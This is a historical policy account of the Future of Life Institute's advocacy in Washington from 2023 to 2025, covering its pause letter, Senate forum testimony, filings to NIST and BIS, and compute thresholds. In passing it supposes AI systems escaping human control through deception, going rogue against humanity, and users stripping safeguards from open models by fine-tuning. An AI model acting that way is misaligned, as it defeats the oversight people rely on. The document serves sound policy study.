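# The Future of Life Institute in Washington, 2023 to 2025

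## From the pause letter to the Senate forum, March to December 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, mainly artificial intelligence (AI). Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anthony Aguirre founded it in March 2014 with Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tegmark is its president and Aguirre its executive director. FLI became widely known in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. From then until the end of 2025, it made a series of more detailed requests to the US Congress and federal agencies.

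Those requests use three technical terms. A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of task, including some its designers did not plan for. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and it often serves as a rough proxy for the model's capability. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

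### The pause letter

In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. FLI also asked governments for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing hardware, watermarks on synthetic content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Much of what FLI later asked of Congress is on that list. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures.

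Fortune (2023) pointed out that FLI had not explained how anyone would verify a halt. Two days later, FLI partly answered this in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which said the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of compute but did not specify the threshold or a method of inspection.

Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute conceded in its newsletter that no pause had followed and that the race between the companies had, if anything, intensified. Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate halt and had mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether development should slow down. This aim was more modest than the letter's call for laboratories to stop immediately, and Tegmark described it only after the laboratories had failed to stop.

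The public debate did change. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, and pointed to worried voters, voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from technology companies, and a rush from Europe to China to finish regulations. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were reaching the public in the same months, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the change was due to the letter. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter had lost credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed. Aguirre dismissed the voluntary commitments as far too weak and hoped for US legislation in 2024.

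### How outsiders advise Washington

An organisation that wants a federal law or rule can make its case in several ways. At a congressional hearing, invited witnesses testify on the record, usually in public, and each member gets a few minutes for questions. In a closed forum, legislators listen to experts in private, and the public has to rely on written statements and what participants tell reporters. A federal agency preparing a rule, report or guideline can issue a request for comment, which anyone may answer in writing. Lobbyists meet legislators and their staff directly, and federal law requires them to disclose their clients and subjects, but not what they said. Documents from these channels can prove that an organisation asked for something, but evidence that anyone in government acted on the request has to come from the government's side.

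FLI's first detailed request to Congress that summer was a comment on a hearing. On 25 July 2023 a Senate subcommittee took testimony on principles for regulating AI. Aguirre (2023), in *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, responded the same day with five principles of his own:

1. legal and technical means for the federal government to impose an immediate pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4;
2. registration of large groups of computing hardware;
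3. a rigorous process for auditing risks and biases;
4. licences for deploying powerful systems, which developers would get only by proving them safe, secure and ethical;
5. clear red lines for risks that are intolerable under any circumstances.

Registration supplies some of what the pause letter lacked, because a regulator who knows where the large clusters are and who runs them can start to check whether a pause is holding. Aguirre also asked for money for technical safety research and cited polling in which the public favoured a pause by five to one.

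### The Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, the Democrat who then led the Senate majority, doubted that hearings alone could produce good AI law. In a June 2023 speech, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he argued that Congress had little experience of AI to build on and that even experts were unsure which questions to ask. He said that if senators relied on the usual opening statements and five-minute rounds of questions, the technology would move on before they acted. He therefore planned a series of "AI Insight Forums", where developers, scientists, unions, civil rights groups and sceptics would debate together and try to reach a consensus, though committees would still write the bills.

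*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) covers all nine forums, held from 13 September to 6 December 2023. The organisers kept the press out. At the first, more than 65 senators listened to 22 guests, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, but could not ask questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a terrible precedent for making law. When Schumer asked the guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, they all raised their hands. Roll Call (2023) reported that this agreement did not extend to details such as a proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for a new federal agency to license certain kinds of AI. Under licensing, a developer would need the government's approval before building or releasing a system.

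Tegmark attended the second forum, on innovation, on 24 October 2023, six days before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The other 20 guests included the investor Marc Andreessen, who had published a manifesto against AI regulation the week before.

### What Tegmark asked for

*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) divided AI into three categories and called for the government to treat each differently.

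| Category | Tegmark's definition | Treatment he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Built for a specific task or domain | Mostly existing agencies and rules; audits and licences for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure |
| Controllable general-purpose AI | Handles many tasks about as well as the brightest people, and possibly better than them in some domains | Audits and licences before deployment for highly capable systems, and a central federal authority |
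| Uncontrollable AI, or superintelligence | Far exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks | No licence even for development until safeguards are certain to suffice |

Tegmark held that people cannot, by definition, understand or control a system that far exceeds them, which assumes a conclusion his opponents would want him to argue for. He would still have allowed licences once the government could be "absolutely certain" that protocols would keep such systems in check. If his definition is right, no protocol could ever do that, so in practice he was asking for a ban with no clear way of ending it.

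His licensing scheme would have worked in stages. Before training, auditors would examine the developer's safety and security protocols. Before deployment, independent auditors would assess the system's risks, reliability and ethics, and the developer could deploy it only after showing that the expected benefits outweighed the harms. The auditors would also judge the danger of publishing the model weights, which cannot be undone, and the licence could restrict publication. Monitoring would continue for as long as the system was in use, much as drug companies must track side effects after a medicine goes on sale. Tegmark often compared his plan to drug regulation, and Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026) reports that he contrasted AI companies with drug companies in January 2026.

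A check before deployment comes too late if building the system is itself dangerous. When Albergotti raised this problem, Tegmark pointed to biosafety laboratories, where the government oversees dangerous research as well as finished products. His Senate statement calls for barring the development of uncontrollable AI, but it gives officials no test for telling, before a training run begins, whether the run would produce such a system.

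He also wanted mandatory cybersecurity standards for developers of advanced AI. To enforce them, he proposed that companies register large purchases or leases of computing hardware and large training runs, but he did not say how large. In the September interview he had compared big clusters of AI chips to enriched uranium, because few companies make the chips and the facilities are visible from space. He conceded in the same interview that developers would learn to build equally capable systems with far less hardware. As they do, a fixed registration threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous systems.

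The central federal authority would monitor and regulate general-purpose systems and advise other agencies. Tegmark argued that a bank regulator or a health regulator can handle a narrow system in its own field, but that a general-purpose system spans all their fields at once. Developers of advanced general-purpose systems would be liable for the harm those systems cause. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover text or images that an AI system generates. Finally, he asked for more federal money for research on AI safety, risk measurement, and countermeasures against misuse.

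These recommendations do not include Aguirre's request for a power to pause everything above GPT-4. Instead, they include refusing licences for superintelligence, a narrower restriction with no six-month limit.

On 25 October, one day after the forum, FLI published a second request with Encode Justice, a youth movement that campaigns on AI. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) went to the four senators who hosted the forums and to four members of the House. The two groups supported a tiered licensing system like the one Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Evaluators would look for bias and manipulation as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. The groups wanted a new body similar to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to run the licensing system. The highway agency is a strange model for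 a licensing authority, and Tegmark's comparison with drug approval fits the proposal better, because the agency does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and the agency tests and recalls cars afterwards.

### Superintelligence at the forum

In the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, Tegmark said that he had tried to raise superintelligence at the forum and that a fellow speaker had recommended leaving it alone. He was convinced that it could arrive within three years. He said Congress needed to "walk the walk" and pass laws. In FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer’s second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding* (2023), he similarly described a "great unwillingness" to discuss large-scale risks at all. He told Henshall (2023), who covered the forum for Time, that the attitude was like climate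 denial.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser who was also a guest, remembered it a little differently. He told VentureBeat that existential risk had come up but had not dominated. The forum was closed, so there is no public transcript to check. Although the subject was largely off the agenda on 24 October, Schumer had listed "guarding against doomsday scenarios" as a forum topic in June, and he gave it a session in December. The senators' main takeaway from the October session was funding, and Schumer told reporters that the guests had agreed on at least $32 billion in federal money. Licensing was less well received. Evan Smith, who runs the supply-chain company Altana AI, counted a new agency to license all AI among the "most extreme positions" in the room and was glad to hear firm objections to it.

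Tegmark's three years ended in October 2026. By then AI models had outdone human experts in several fields, but no known system met his own definition, which was to far exceed people at virtually all cognitive tasks. He had said this "could" happen within three years, and he had told Albergotti that he did not know when it would.

### Did Three Mile Island destroy an industry?

Tegmark presented regulation as a way to protect innovation, and his main evidence was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He wrote that better oversight could probably have prevented it, because engineers at the company that developed the defective mechanism had found the flaw beforehand and had not warned customers. The accident turned the public against nuclear power, reactionary rules made new plants too expensive, and the government authorised no new ones for more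 than 30 years. He argued that an AI industry without proper oversight risks the same fate.

The order figures do not fit this account. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, published a year after the accident, put orders for new reactors at 41 in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, construction costs had more than doubled, and the average time needed to build a plant had risen from about seven years to twelve. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities had already deferred construction of 70 reactors on order by the end of September 1974. Koomey (2013), in *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, concludes that it was not. He and Nathan Hultman calculated that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010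 came before the accident. An earlier article on his website, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?*, adds that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

The other 60 percent of the cancellations came after the Three Mile Island accident, and Time's *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled* described an industry that had barely been progressing and then came to a near standstill. The accident worsened a decline that had already begun.

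The case is also awkward for Tegmark's proposed remedy, because nuclear power already had a federal regulator that licensed every plant. The presidential commission on the accident blamed that regulator in part, and the commission's chairman called it "an agency hypnotized by equipment". This is an argument for a competent regulator, which creating an agency does not guarantee. Time also listed tighter government rules among the reasons for the rising costs, and opponents of AI licensing fear the same effect. The case still supports the narrower lesson that an industry can lose public trust after a serious accident and face harsher rules than it otherwise would have.

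### Were the systems of 2023 enough?

Tegmark also wrote that, even without stronger models, the AI systems of 2023 could be refined to deliver almost all the benefits people had so far imagined from AI and to keep growth accelerating for decades.

Results from 2026 count against this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) examines a result from work with the AI model Fable that refuted a long-standing conjecture in algebra. Both came from models much stronger than GPT-4. They do not settle the question, since Tegmark was thinking in decades and nobody spent the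 intervening years refining GPT-4 instead, but nothing suggests that refinement alone would have got it that far.

Tegmark would probably reply that these are still controllable general-purpose systems, since his definition of that category allows AI that exceeds the brightest people in some domains, such as mathematics or software security. With that reply he could keep his claim that nobody needs superintelligence, but he would have to drop the claim that nobody needed anything beyond the systems of 2023. That weakens the case for stopping at GPT-4, which Aguirre was still urging in July. Tegmark would also be assuming that the systems can be controlled. The category depends mostly on how capable a system is, and only testing could show whether its developer can really control it.

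### Ng and Omaar in December

The forum on "doomsday scenarios" met on 6 December 2023. Its guests included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both prominent signatories of the pause letter, but not Tegmark. Two other guests submitted statements that address the basis of FLI's position.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who manages the investment firm AI Fund, argued that the government should regulate applications of AI and leave the technology alone. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* compares AI to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can go into a dangerous medical device or an armed drone, so it makes sense to regulate devices and drones but not to regulate motors by horsepower. Ng thought training compute was an equally poor measure of risk and preferred to look at what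 an application does and how many people it reaches. He argued that licensing would "pull up the ladder" behind the large companies and that burdensome rules on open-source software would protect them further.

FLI's documents contain a partial answer to Ng. Tegmark agreed that existing rules, perhaps with small changes, may be enough for narrow AI. His case for going further is that a general-purpose model has no single application for a sector regulator to examine and, unlike a motor, can do things its designers never planned. FLI claimed only that compute is a good proxy for how powerful a model is, which is compatible with Ng's point that small models can do harm too. FLI had also said that its pause concerned a very small pool of developers. That is true of a six-month pause, but Ng's worry about newcomers stands, because a permanent licensing system would also apply to every newcomer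 that caught up with those developers.

Ng and Tegmark disagree most sharply about open models. Ng expected openness to make AI safer, because many people can find and patch the flaws in open software. Tegmark stressed that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and The Decoder reported that he compared sharing powerful models to handing out blueprints for biological weapons. The two arguments concern different dangers, because a patch helps users who want the flaw fixed but does not stop someone who has downloaded the weights to misuse them.

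Ng also tried to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction. He multiplied his upper estimates of the chances that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity (1 in 1,000), that other leading systems fail to notice or stop it (1 in 100), and that it gains the means to kill everyone (1 in 100).

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

This is his figure for the next hundred years, and he called it an illustration that rests on debatable assumptions. The result is very sensitive to them. If each step were ten times as likely, it would be 1 in 10,000. The steps also may not be independent, because if the leading systems come out of similar training, the flaw that turns one of them rogue may also stop the others from raising the alarm. And the calculation covers only one route to disaster. It is still more definite than anything in FLI's documents,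 where the institute argues that superhuman AI seems possible, that many laboratories are trying to build it, and that the consequences would be profound if the worriers are right. Ng complained that most arguments for extinction risk boil down to "it could happen", and that complaint has some force against FLI's argument.

He also questioned the motives of nonprofits, writing that they have a financial incentive to "create phantoms" so that they can raise money to fight them. But FLI had an endowment of about $666 million in 2021 and hardly depended on raising money from frightened small donors. Russell raised a similar suspicion about the other side, telling Miller that the guests who put the risk of doom at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

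Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (2023) to talk of "God-like AI" and of scientists playing God, which she thought polarised the debate and crowded out practical discussion. She recalled the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and halting physics research would have been a mistake. Her criticism could apply to Tegmark, who had told the Examiner in October that superintelligence amounts to "playing God". The collider is a weaker parallel than it looks, however, because its builders were not trying to make such a black hole, while FLI could point out that many AI companies state human-level general intelligence as their goal.

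Omaar did not want policymakers to ignore the risk. She suggested an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, which would define artificial general intelligence, design tests for it, watch for its arrival and plan a response. Tegmark thought a warning at that point would come too late, because he expected people to lose control of any system far more capable than they were. But his own plan required officials to recognise such a system before anyone had built it, and his statement included no tests like the ones Omaar proposed.

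## Advice to federal agencies under Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order only within his existing powers, so Biden could not use one to create the licensing authority Tegmark wanted. The order set deadlines for agencies to produce new guidelines, rules and reports, and several agencies asked the public for advice. FLI's policy staff responded in 2024 with filings far more technical than the pause letter.

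### What the order required

Much of the order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), depends on the term "dual-use foundation model". A model has to meet five conditions to count as one:

- its developer trained it on broad data;
- it generally uses self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels;
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters;
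- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety.

Examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards meant to stop users from using these abilities.

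Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of such models report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second.

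These were duties to report. They gave officials information about a dangerous model but no power to refuse its release.

The order gave two other Commerce Department agencies assignments relevant to FLI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write red-teaming guidelines and a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had to consult the public about models whose weights anyone can download and then advise the president.

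### Klein and Chaudhry

Landon Klein and Hamza Chaudhry appear most often in FLI's filings. Klein, FLI's director of US policy, has a doctorate in neuroscience and used to advise the California State Assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection, according to Future of Life Institute's *Landon Klein*. Chaudhry, then a US policy specialist, was the contact for FLI's filing to NIST and for both of its 2024 filings to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls. He and Klein signed one of the BIS filings as authors, and FLI credits the other BIS filing and the NIST filing to its US policy team. Future of Life Institute's *Hamza Chaudhry* gives his later post as AI and National Security Lead. He held that post when he wrote a background paper for an expert meeting on AI and cyber risk, which the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported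 on in January 2026.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST*, posted on 21 February 2024, identified a gap in the Risk Management Framework, which has no thresholds for tolerable risk. By FLI's reading, a developer could follow the framework and still release a model that it had found gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen. The developer could document the finding and judge the risk acceptable to itself, without any input from the people the pathogen might kill.

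FLI wanted NIST to set minimum red lines, covering catastrophic harm as well as fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. Companies would add their own before each assessment. A company whose project crossed a line would have to stop the project or fix the problem. Setting limits in advance is useful because a company cannot easily move them after it sees the results, when a profitable product is at stake. But the framework is voluntary, so the red lines would bind only companies that chose to follow it. FLI recognised this and asked NIST to evaluate companies independently and certify those that complied.

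FLI's second remedy was red-teaming by outsiders, which added some detail to Tegmark's call for audits. Many developers already hired external testers, but they chose the testers themselves. FLI preferred that the government do the testing. Where it could not, NIST would set criteria for the testers' expertise and independence. Testers with "black-box" access mostly send prompts to a model and look at its answers. FLI wanted them to also have the exact model intended for release, details of its safeguards and the results of the company's internal tests. Companies feared leaks of trade secrets, so FLI proposed on-site testing and nondisclosure agreements.

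The filing also covered military AI, which the order mostly exempted. FLI argued that NIST already writes standards for equipment such as detectors of chemical and nuclear material and could do the same for military AI. It asked NIST to work on technical standards with China as well as allies, arguing that the United States is safer if its adversaries' AI behaves predictably.

The filing's summary mistakenly cites Executive Order 13960, an earlier order on the government's own use of AI. The rest of the filing concerns Order 14110.

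### From "and" to "or"

FLI wanted NIST to replace "and" with "or" in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The "and" joins four conditions about how a model is built and what it can be used for to a fifth about dangerous abilities. This was FLI's smallest request, but it would have had one of the largest effects.

| Type of model | With "and" | With "or", as FLI meant it |
|---|---|---|
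| Large and general, with dangerous abilities | Covered | Covered |
| Large and general, with no known dangerous abilities | Not covered | Covered |
| Small or specialised, with dangerous abilities | Not covered | Covered |
| Small or specialised, with no known dangerous abilities | Not covered | Not covered |

The case for adding small or specialised dangerous models to the definition is strong. The original definition would exclude a model with two billion parameters that could design a new toxin, purely because of its size. The order partly addressed this by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data, but that threshold did not apply to dangerous models trained on chemistry or computer code.

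FLI argued that every large general model should be classed as dual-use because such models can have abilities nobody has noticed yet. That is a good reason to test them but a weaker reason to call them all dual-use, because the label would no longer distinguish models that have shown a dangerous ability from those that have not.

The proposed wording is also ambiguous. Only semicolons separate the first four conditions, so a strict reader could take the "or" to mean that any one of the five is enough. Almost every language model would then meet the definition, because almost all are trained on broad data. FLI's explanation makes clear that it did not mean this, but the definition has to be clear without the explanation.

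### What NIST published

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the generative AI companion that appeared in July, includes weaker versions of some of what FLI asked for. NIST suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds for deciding whether to deploy a system, draw up a plan to halt any system that poses "unacceptable negative risk", and reconsider their risk tolerance when severe harm is possible. But these suggestions come under a heading about "the organization's risk tolerance", so the developer still decides what is acceptable. FLI's main complaint also applies to the new document.

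NIST recommends independent evaluations in proportion to the risks, but the recommendation does not set the criteria for independence that FLI wanted. NIST also notes that data attached to synthetic content can identify the model's developer, a practice FLI had asked it to make standard. The document is limited to risks with existing evidence and leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems, which include much of what had led FLI to write the pause letter.

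In a footnote, NIST quotes the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but omits its last condition, which concerns dangerous abilities. Read literally, the footnote covers every large general model, as FLI wished, but still leaves out small dangerous ones. It seems more likely that NIST meant to shorten the quotation than to change the definition.

NIST says public comments informed the document, but it does not credit any commenter for the parts that resemble FLI's requests. Halt plans and independent evaluation are common ideas in risk management, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that NIST took them from FLI.

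### The secure-hardware demonstration

FLI posted a second filing on 21 February 2024, in response to a BIS rule on exports of advanced chips. The rule was separate from Order 14110, but FLI applied the filing's technical ideas to the order's reporting rule later that year. Chaudhry and Klein (2024) argued in *FLI Response to BIS* that smugglers were already getting around export controls and that the controls target countries regardless of what a buyer does with the chips. Controls built into the chips could target specific uses. FLI had worked with Mithril Security, a startup, to show that one such control was possible.

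In the demonstration, one party owns a powerful AI model and a second wants to borrow it and run it on its own machines. The owner does not trust the borrower with the weights. Normally the owner would have to hand over the model, and the borrower could copy the weights without the owner knowing.

FLI and Mithril put the model in a secure enclave on an Intel processor. An enclave is a section of memory that the hardware seals off from everyone, including the machine's owner. The borrower can send the model questions and receive answers but cannot read the weights. The model's owner receives trustworthy figures on how much computing the model does and has an off switch that the borrower cannot remove, but cannot see the borrower's data. Chaudhry and Klein imagined the United States leasing advanced models to its allies on these terms.

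They acknowledged that the system ran on ordinary processors and did not perform well enough for real use, although they expected a version for AI chips to work. They also acknowledged that it needed protection against specific attacks on the hardware. The second limit is more serious because a hostile borrower has the machine in its own building and unlimited time to attack it.

The demonstration also dealt with running a finished model, while BIS was largely worried about buyers who train new ones. Chaudhry and Klein had only plans for controlling training. A chip might need remote approval once it detected that it was part of a large cluster. Alternatively, an authority might license a large training run and release the computing power for it in authorised portions. At this stage, FLI asked BIS to consider requiring robust enclaves on advanced chips and to support independent attempts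 to break them. It returned to licensing through chips in its 2025 submission to the Trump administration.

### Open model weights

An enclave and its off switch can protect a model only while the owner keeps the weights secret. FLI told NIST that users can fairly easily remove the safeguards from open models, whose weights are published, by fine-tuning them (training them a little further on new examples). Chaudhry and Klein added that fine-tuning can also strengthen a dangerous ability at little cost, so an open model is riskier than a closed one of the same size. FLI wanted NIST to recommend ways of evaluating the risks before release, and BIS to discuss the special risks of open models in its rule, but it did not propose a ban in either filing.

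NTIA ran the main proceeding on the subject and took comments until 27 March 2024. FLI's website shows no comment in that proceeding or in NTIA's separate inquiry into AI accountability, although the federal dockets may hold one. If FLI did not comment in the main proceeding, it missed the consultation most directly relevant to a danger it had stressed to two other agencies.

The institute's opponents also took part. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that employs Hodan Omaar, urged the government not to restrict open models at all. It compared them to encryption, which also has both civilian and military uses, and argued that restrictions would slow innovation and weaken competition without reducing the risk. The comparison is sound in that US rules cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model, but it is weaker for new American models, because a rule that applies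 before release could still keep the weights private.

Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add compared with closed models or with older tools such as search engines. FLI had compared open models only with closed ones. The comparison with older tools was less favourable to FLI's case in 2024, because in research cited by NIST, language models gave little more help with planning a biological attack than a web search did. That finding applied to the models of the time, and NIST recommended continued monitoring.

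In July 2024, NTIA advised the government not to restrict the release of model weights yet, but to collect evidence on the risks and be ready to act if they grew. The outcome was what the Center for Data Innovation wanted, but NTIA did not accept the argument that restrictions could never be justified.

### The reporting rule

Commerce first used its new reporting power in January 2024, when BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing dual-use models. On 11 September, BIS proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). A company would notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, was acquiring a very large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

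FLI replied on 11 October, the last day for comments. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) made five requests:

1. Companies should describe their safety and security measures and their earlier work on such models, and should report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of finding them.
2. Red-teaming reports should include anonymous profiles of the testers, unusual results and the raw data.
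3. Workers should have a confidential way to report national security risks to BIS.
4. BIS should keep a registry of large concentrations of advanced chips.
5. BIS should plan standards for checking that registry through the chips themselves.

FLI illustrated the second request with an example in which 100 biologists test whether a model helps them make a weapon. The model improves their chances by 10 percent on average, but ten of them get a 20 percent improvement and ten get none. A company that reports only the average hides the ten experts who benefited most, and a single successful attack could be a catastrophe.

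A weakness of the one-week deadline is that it applies only to abilities that nobody could reasonably have expected from the company's plans, and the company would be the first to judge what it had expected. The confidential channel would help, because an employee who disagreed could go straight to BIS.

For the registry, chip makers would report large sales and name the buyers, and data centres would report the type and number of their chips. BIS could then compare these records with what AI developers said. Within a year, sellers would also have to check where chips are by timing signals. A server sends a chip a coded challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method can show that a chip is not on another continent, but it cannot give an exact address.

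FLI also wanted export-controlled chips to run only approved firmware within a year and to support secure enclaves within two. It conceded that these measures might exceed BIS's powers under the order. They would have expanded a system of quarterly emailed reports from a few companies into a much larger system of control over hardware.

### The cluster arithmetic

FLI used the order's definition of a large cluster but questioned it in a footnote. A cluster at the reporting line does 10^20 operations a second. The time it needs to train a model at the 10^26 line is

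10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

A cluster just below the reporting threshold would take only slightly longer, and its owner would not have to report it. It could train seven such models between quarterly reports. The developer would still have to report each training run, but cluster registration is meant to catch developers who fail to do so. The same cluster could train a biological model at the 10^23 threshold in 1,000 seconds, or less than 17 minutes.

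FLI suggested that 10^19 might be a better line:

10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10,000,000 seconds, or about 116 days.

That is somewhat more than a quarter, so any unregistered cluster would need longer than a full reporting period to train a model above the threshold. FLI rounded the figure to the nearest power of ten. Finishing in exactly 91 days would take about 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second.

These are theoretical maximums, and real training runs fall well short of them. If a cluster achieves 40 percent of its maximum, the training times rise to about 29 days and 289 days. The order's threshold would still exclude clusters that can train a reportable model within three months, so FLI's criticism holds. But a threshold of about 3 × 10^19 would then be enough to include them, and fewer companies would have to register.

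BIS had also raised the minimum network speed in the definition from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre. FLI's proposal to go back to the order's wording would have covered clusters with slower networks but might have excluded some spread over several sites.

A lower threshold for computing clusters also does not solve the problem Tegmark had conceded in 2023, that developers would come to need less hardware. Chaudhry and Klein had told BIS in February that it needed explicit authority to change its thresholds and would probably have to lower them. In its 2024 proposals to Congress, FLI used a training threshold of 10^25. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing thresholds, as Ng had done at the Senate forum.

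### After the rescission

BIS had not finalised the rule by mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Engaging with AI Executive Orders*. Within days he signed Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which required his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the old order.

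The rescission mattered less for NIST's generative AI companion, which had never been binding. It removed the president's instruction to collect information under the reporting rule, but the legal power to do so remained, because BIS had based its proposal on the Defense Production Act and on authority it held under an older order. A later president could therefore start the reports again without a new law. FLI had requested five amendments to the rule, which was not yet in force, and BIS had not said which, if any, it would accept.

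## Proposals to Congress, 2024

Executive Order 14110 could make developers report on their models, but only Congress could require licences or change who pays when an AI system does harm. In 2024 FLI commented on bills already before Congress and published its own legislative plan.

### The Thune-Klobuchar bill

In November 2023 Senators John Thune, a Republican whose former aide later joined FLI, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. Its text, in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023), places the strictest duties on "critical-impact" systems, which help run critical infrastructure, collect biometric data without consent or influence criminal justice in ways that pose a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights. An organisation that deployed one would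 have to assess its risks at least 30 days before release and update the assessment at least every two years. The Secretary of Commerce would write testing standards, and organisations would certify their own compliance. According to MeriTalk's *Senators Unveil Certification Bill for High Impact AI*, the sponsors preferred self-certification to licensing because they expected it to cause fewer bottlenecks in government and allow more innovation.

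In its memo *AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) praised the bill of that name as the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress, but considered it inadequate as written. The memo is dated 16 May 2023, which cannot be right, because it describes the bill as already introduced. It also cites a draft of the European Union's AI Act with fines of 1.5 to 7 percent of a company's turnover, the range EU negotiators agreed on in December 2023. FLI posted the file in May 2024, so the correct date is most likely 16 May 2024.

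FLI's main objection was to self-certification. It wanted independent assessors because otherwise companies that profit from a system, and that have misjudged their own systems before, would decide whether they had tested it well enough. FLI was wrong to add that nobody relies on self-certification for aircraft, since the Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. It did so for the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people, and that history supports FLI's case for independent assessors.

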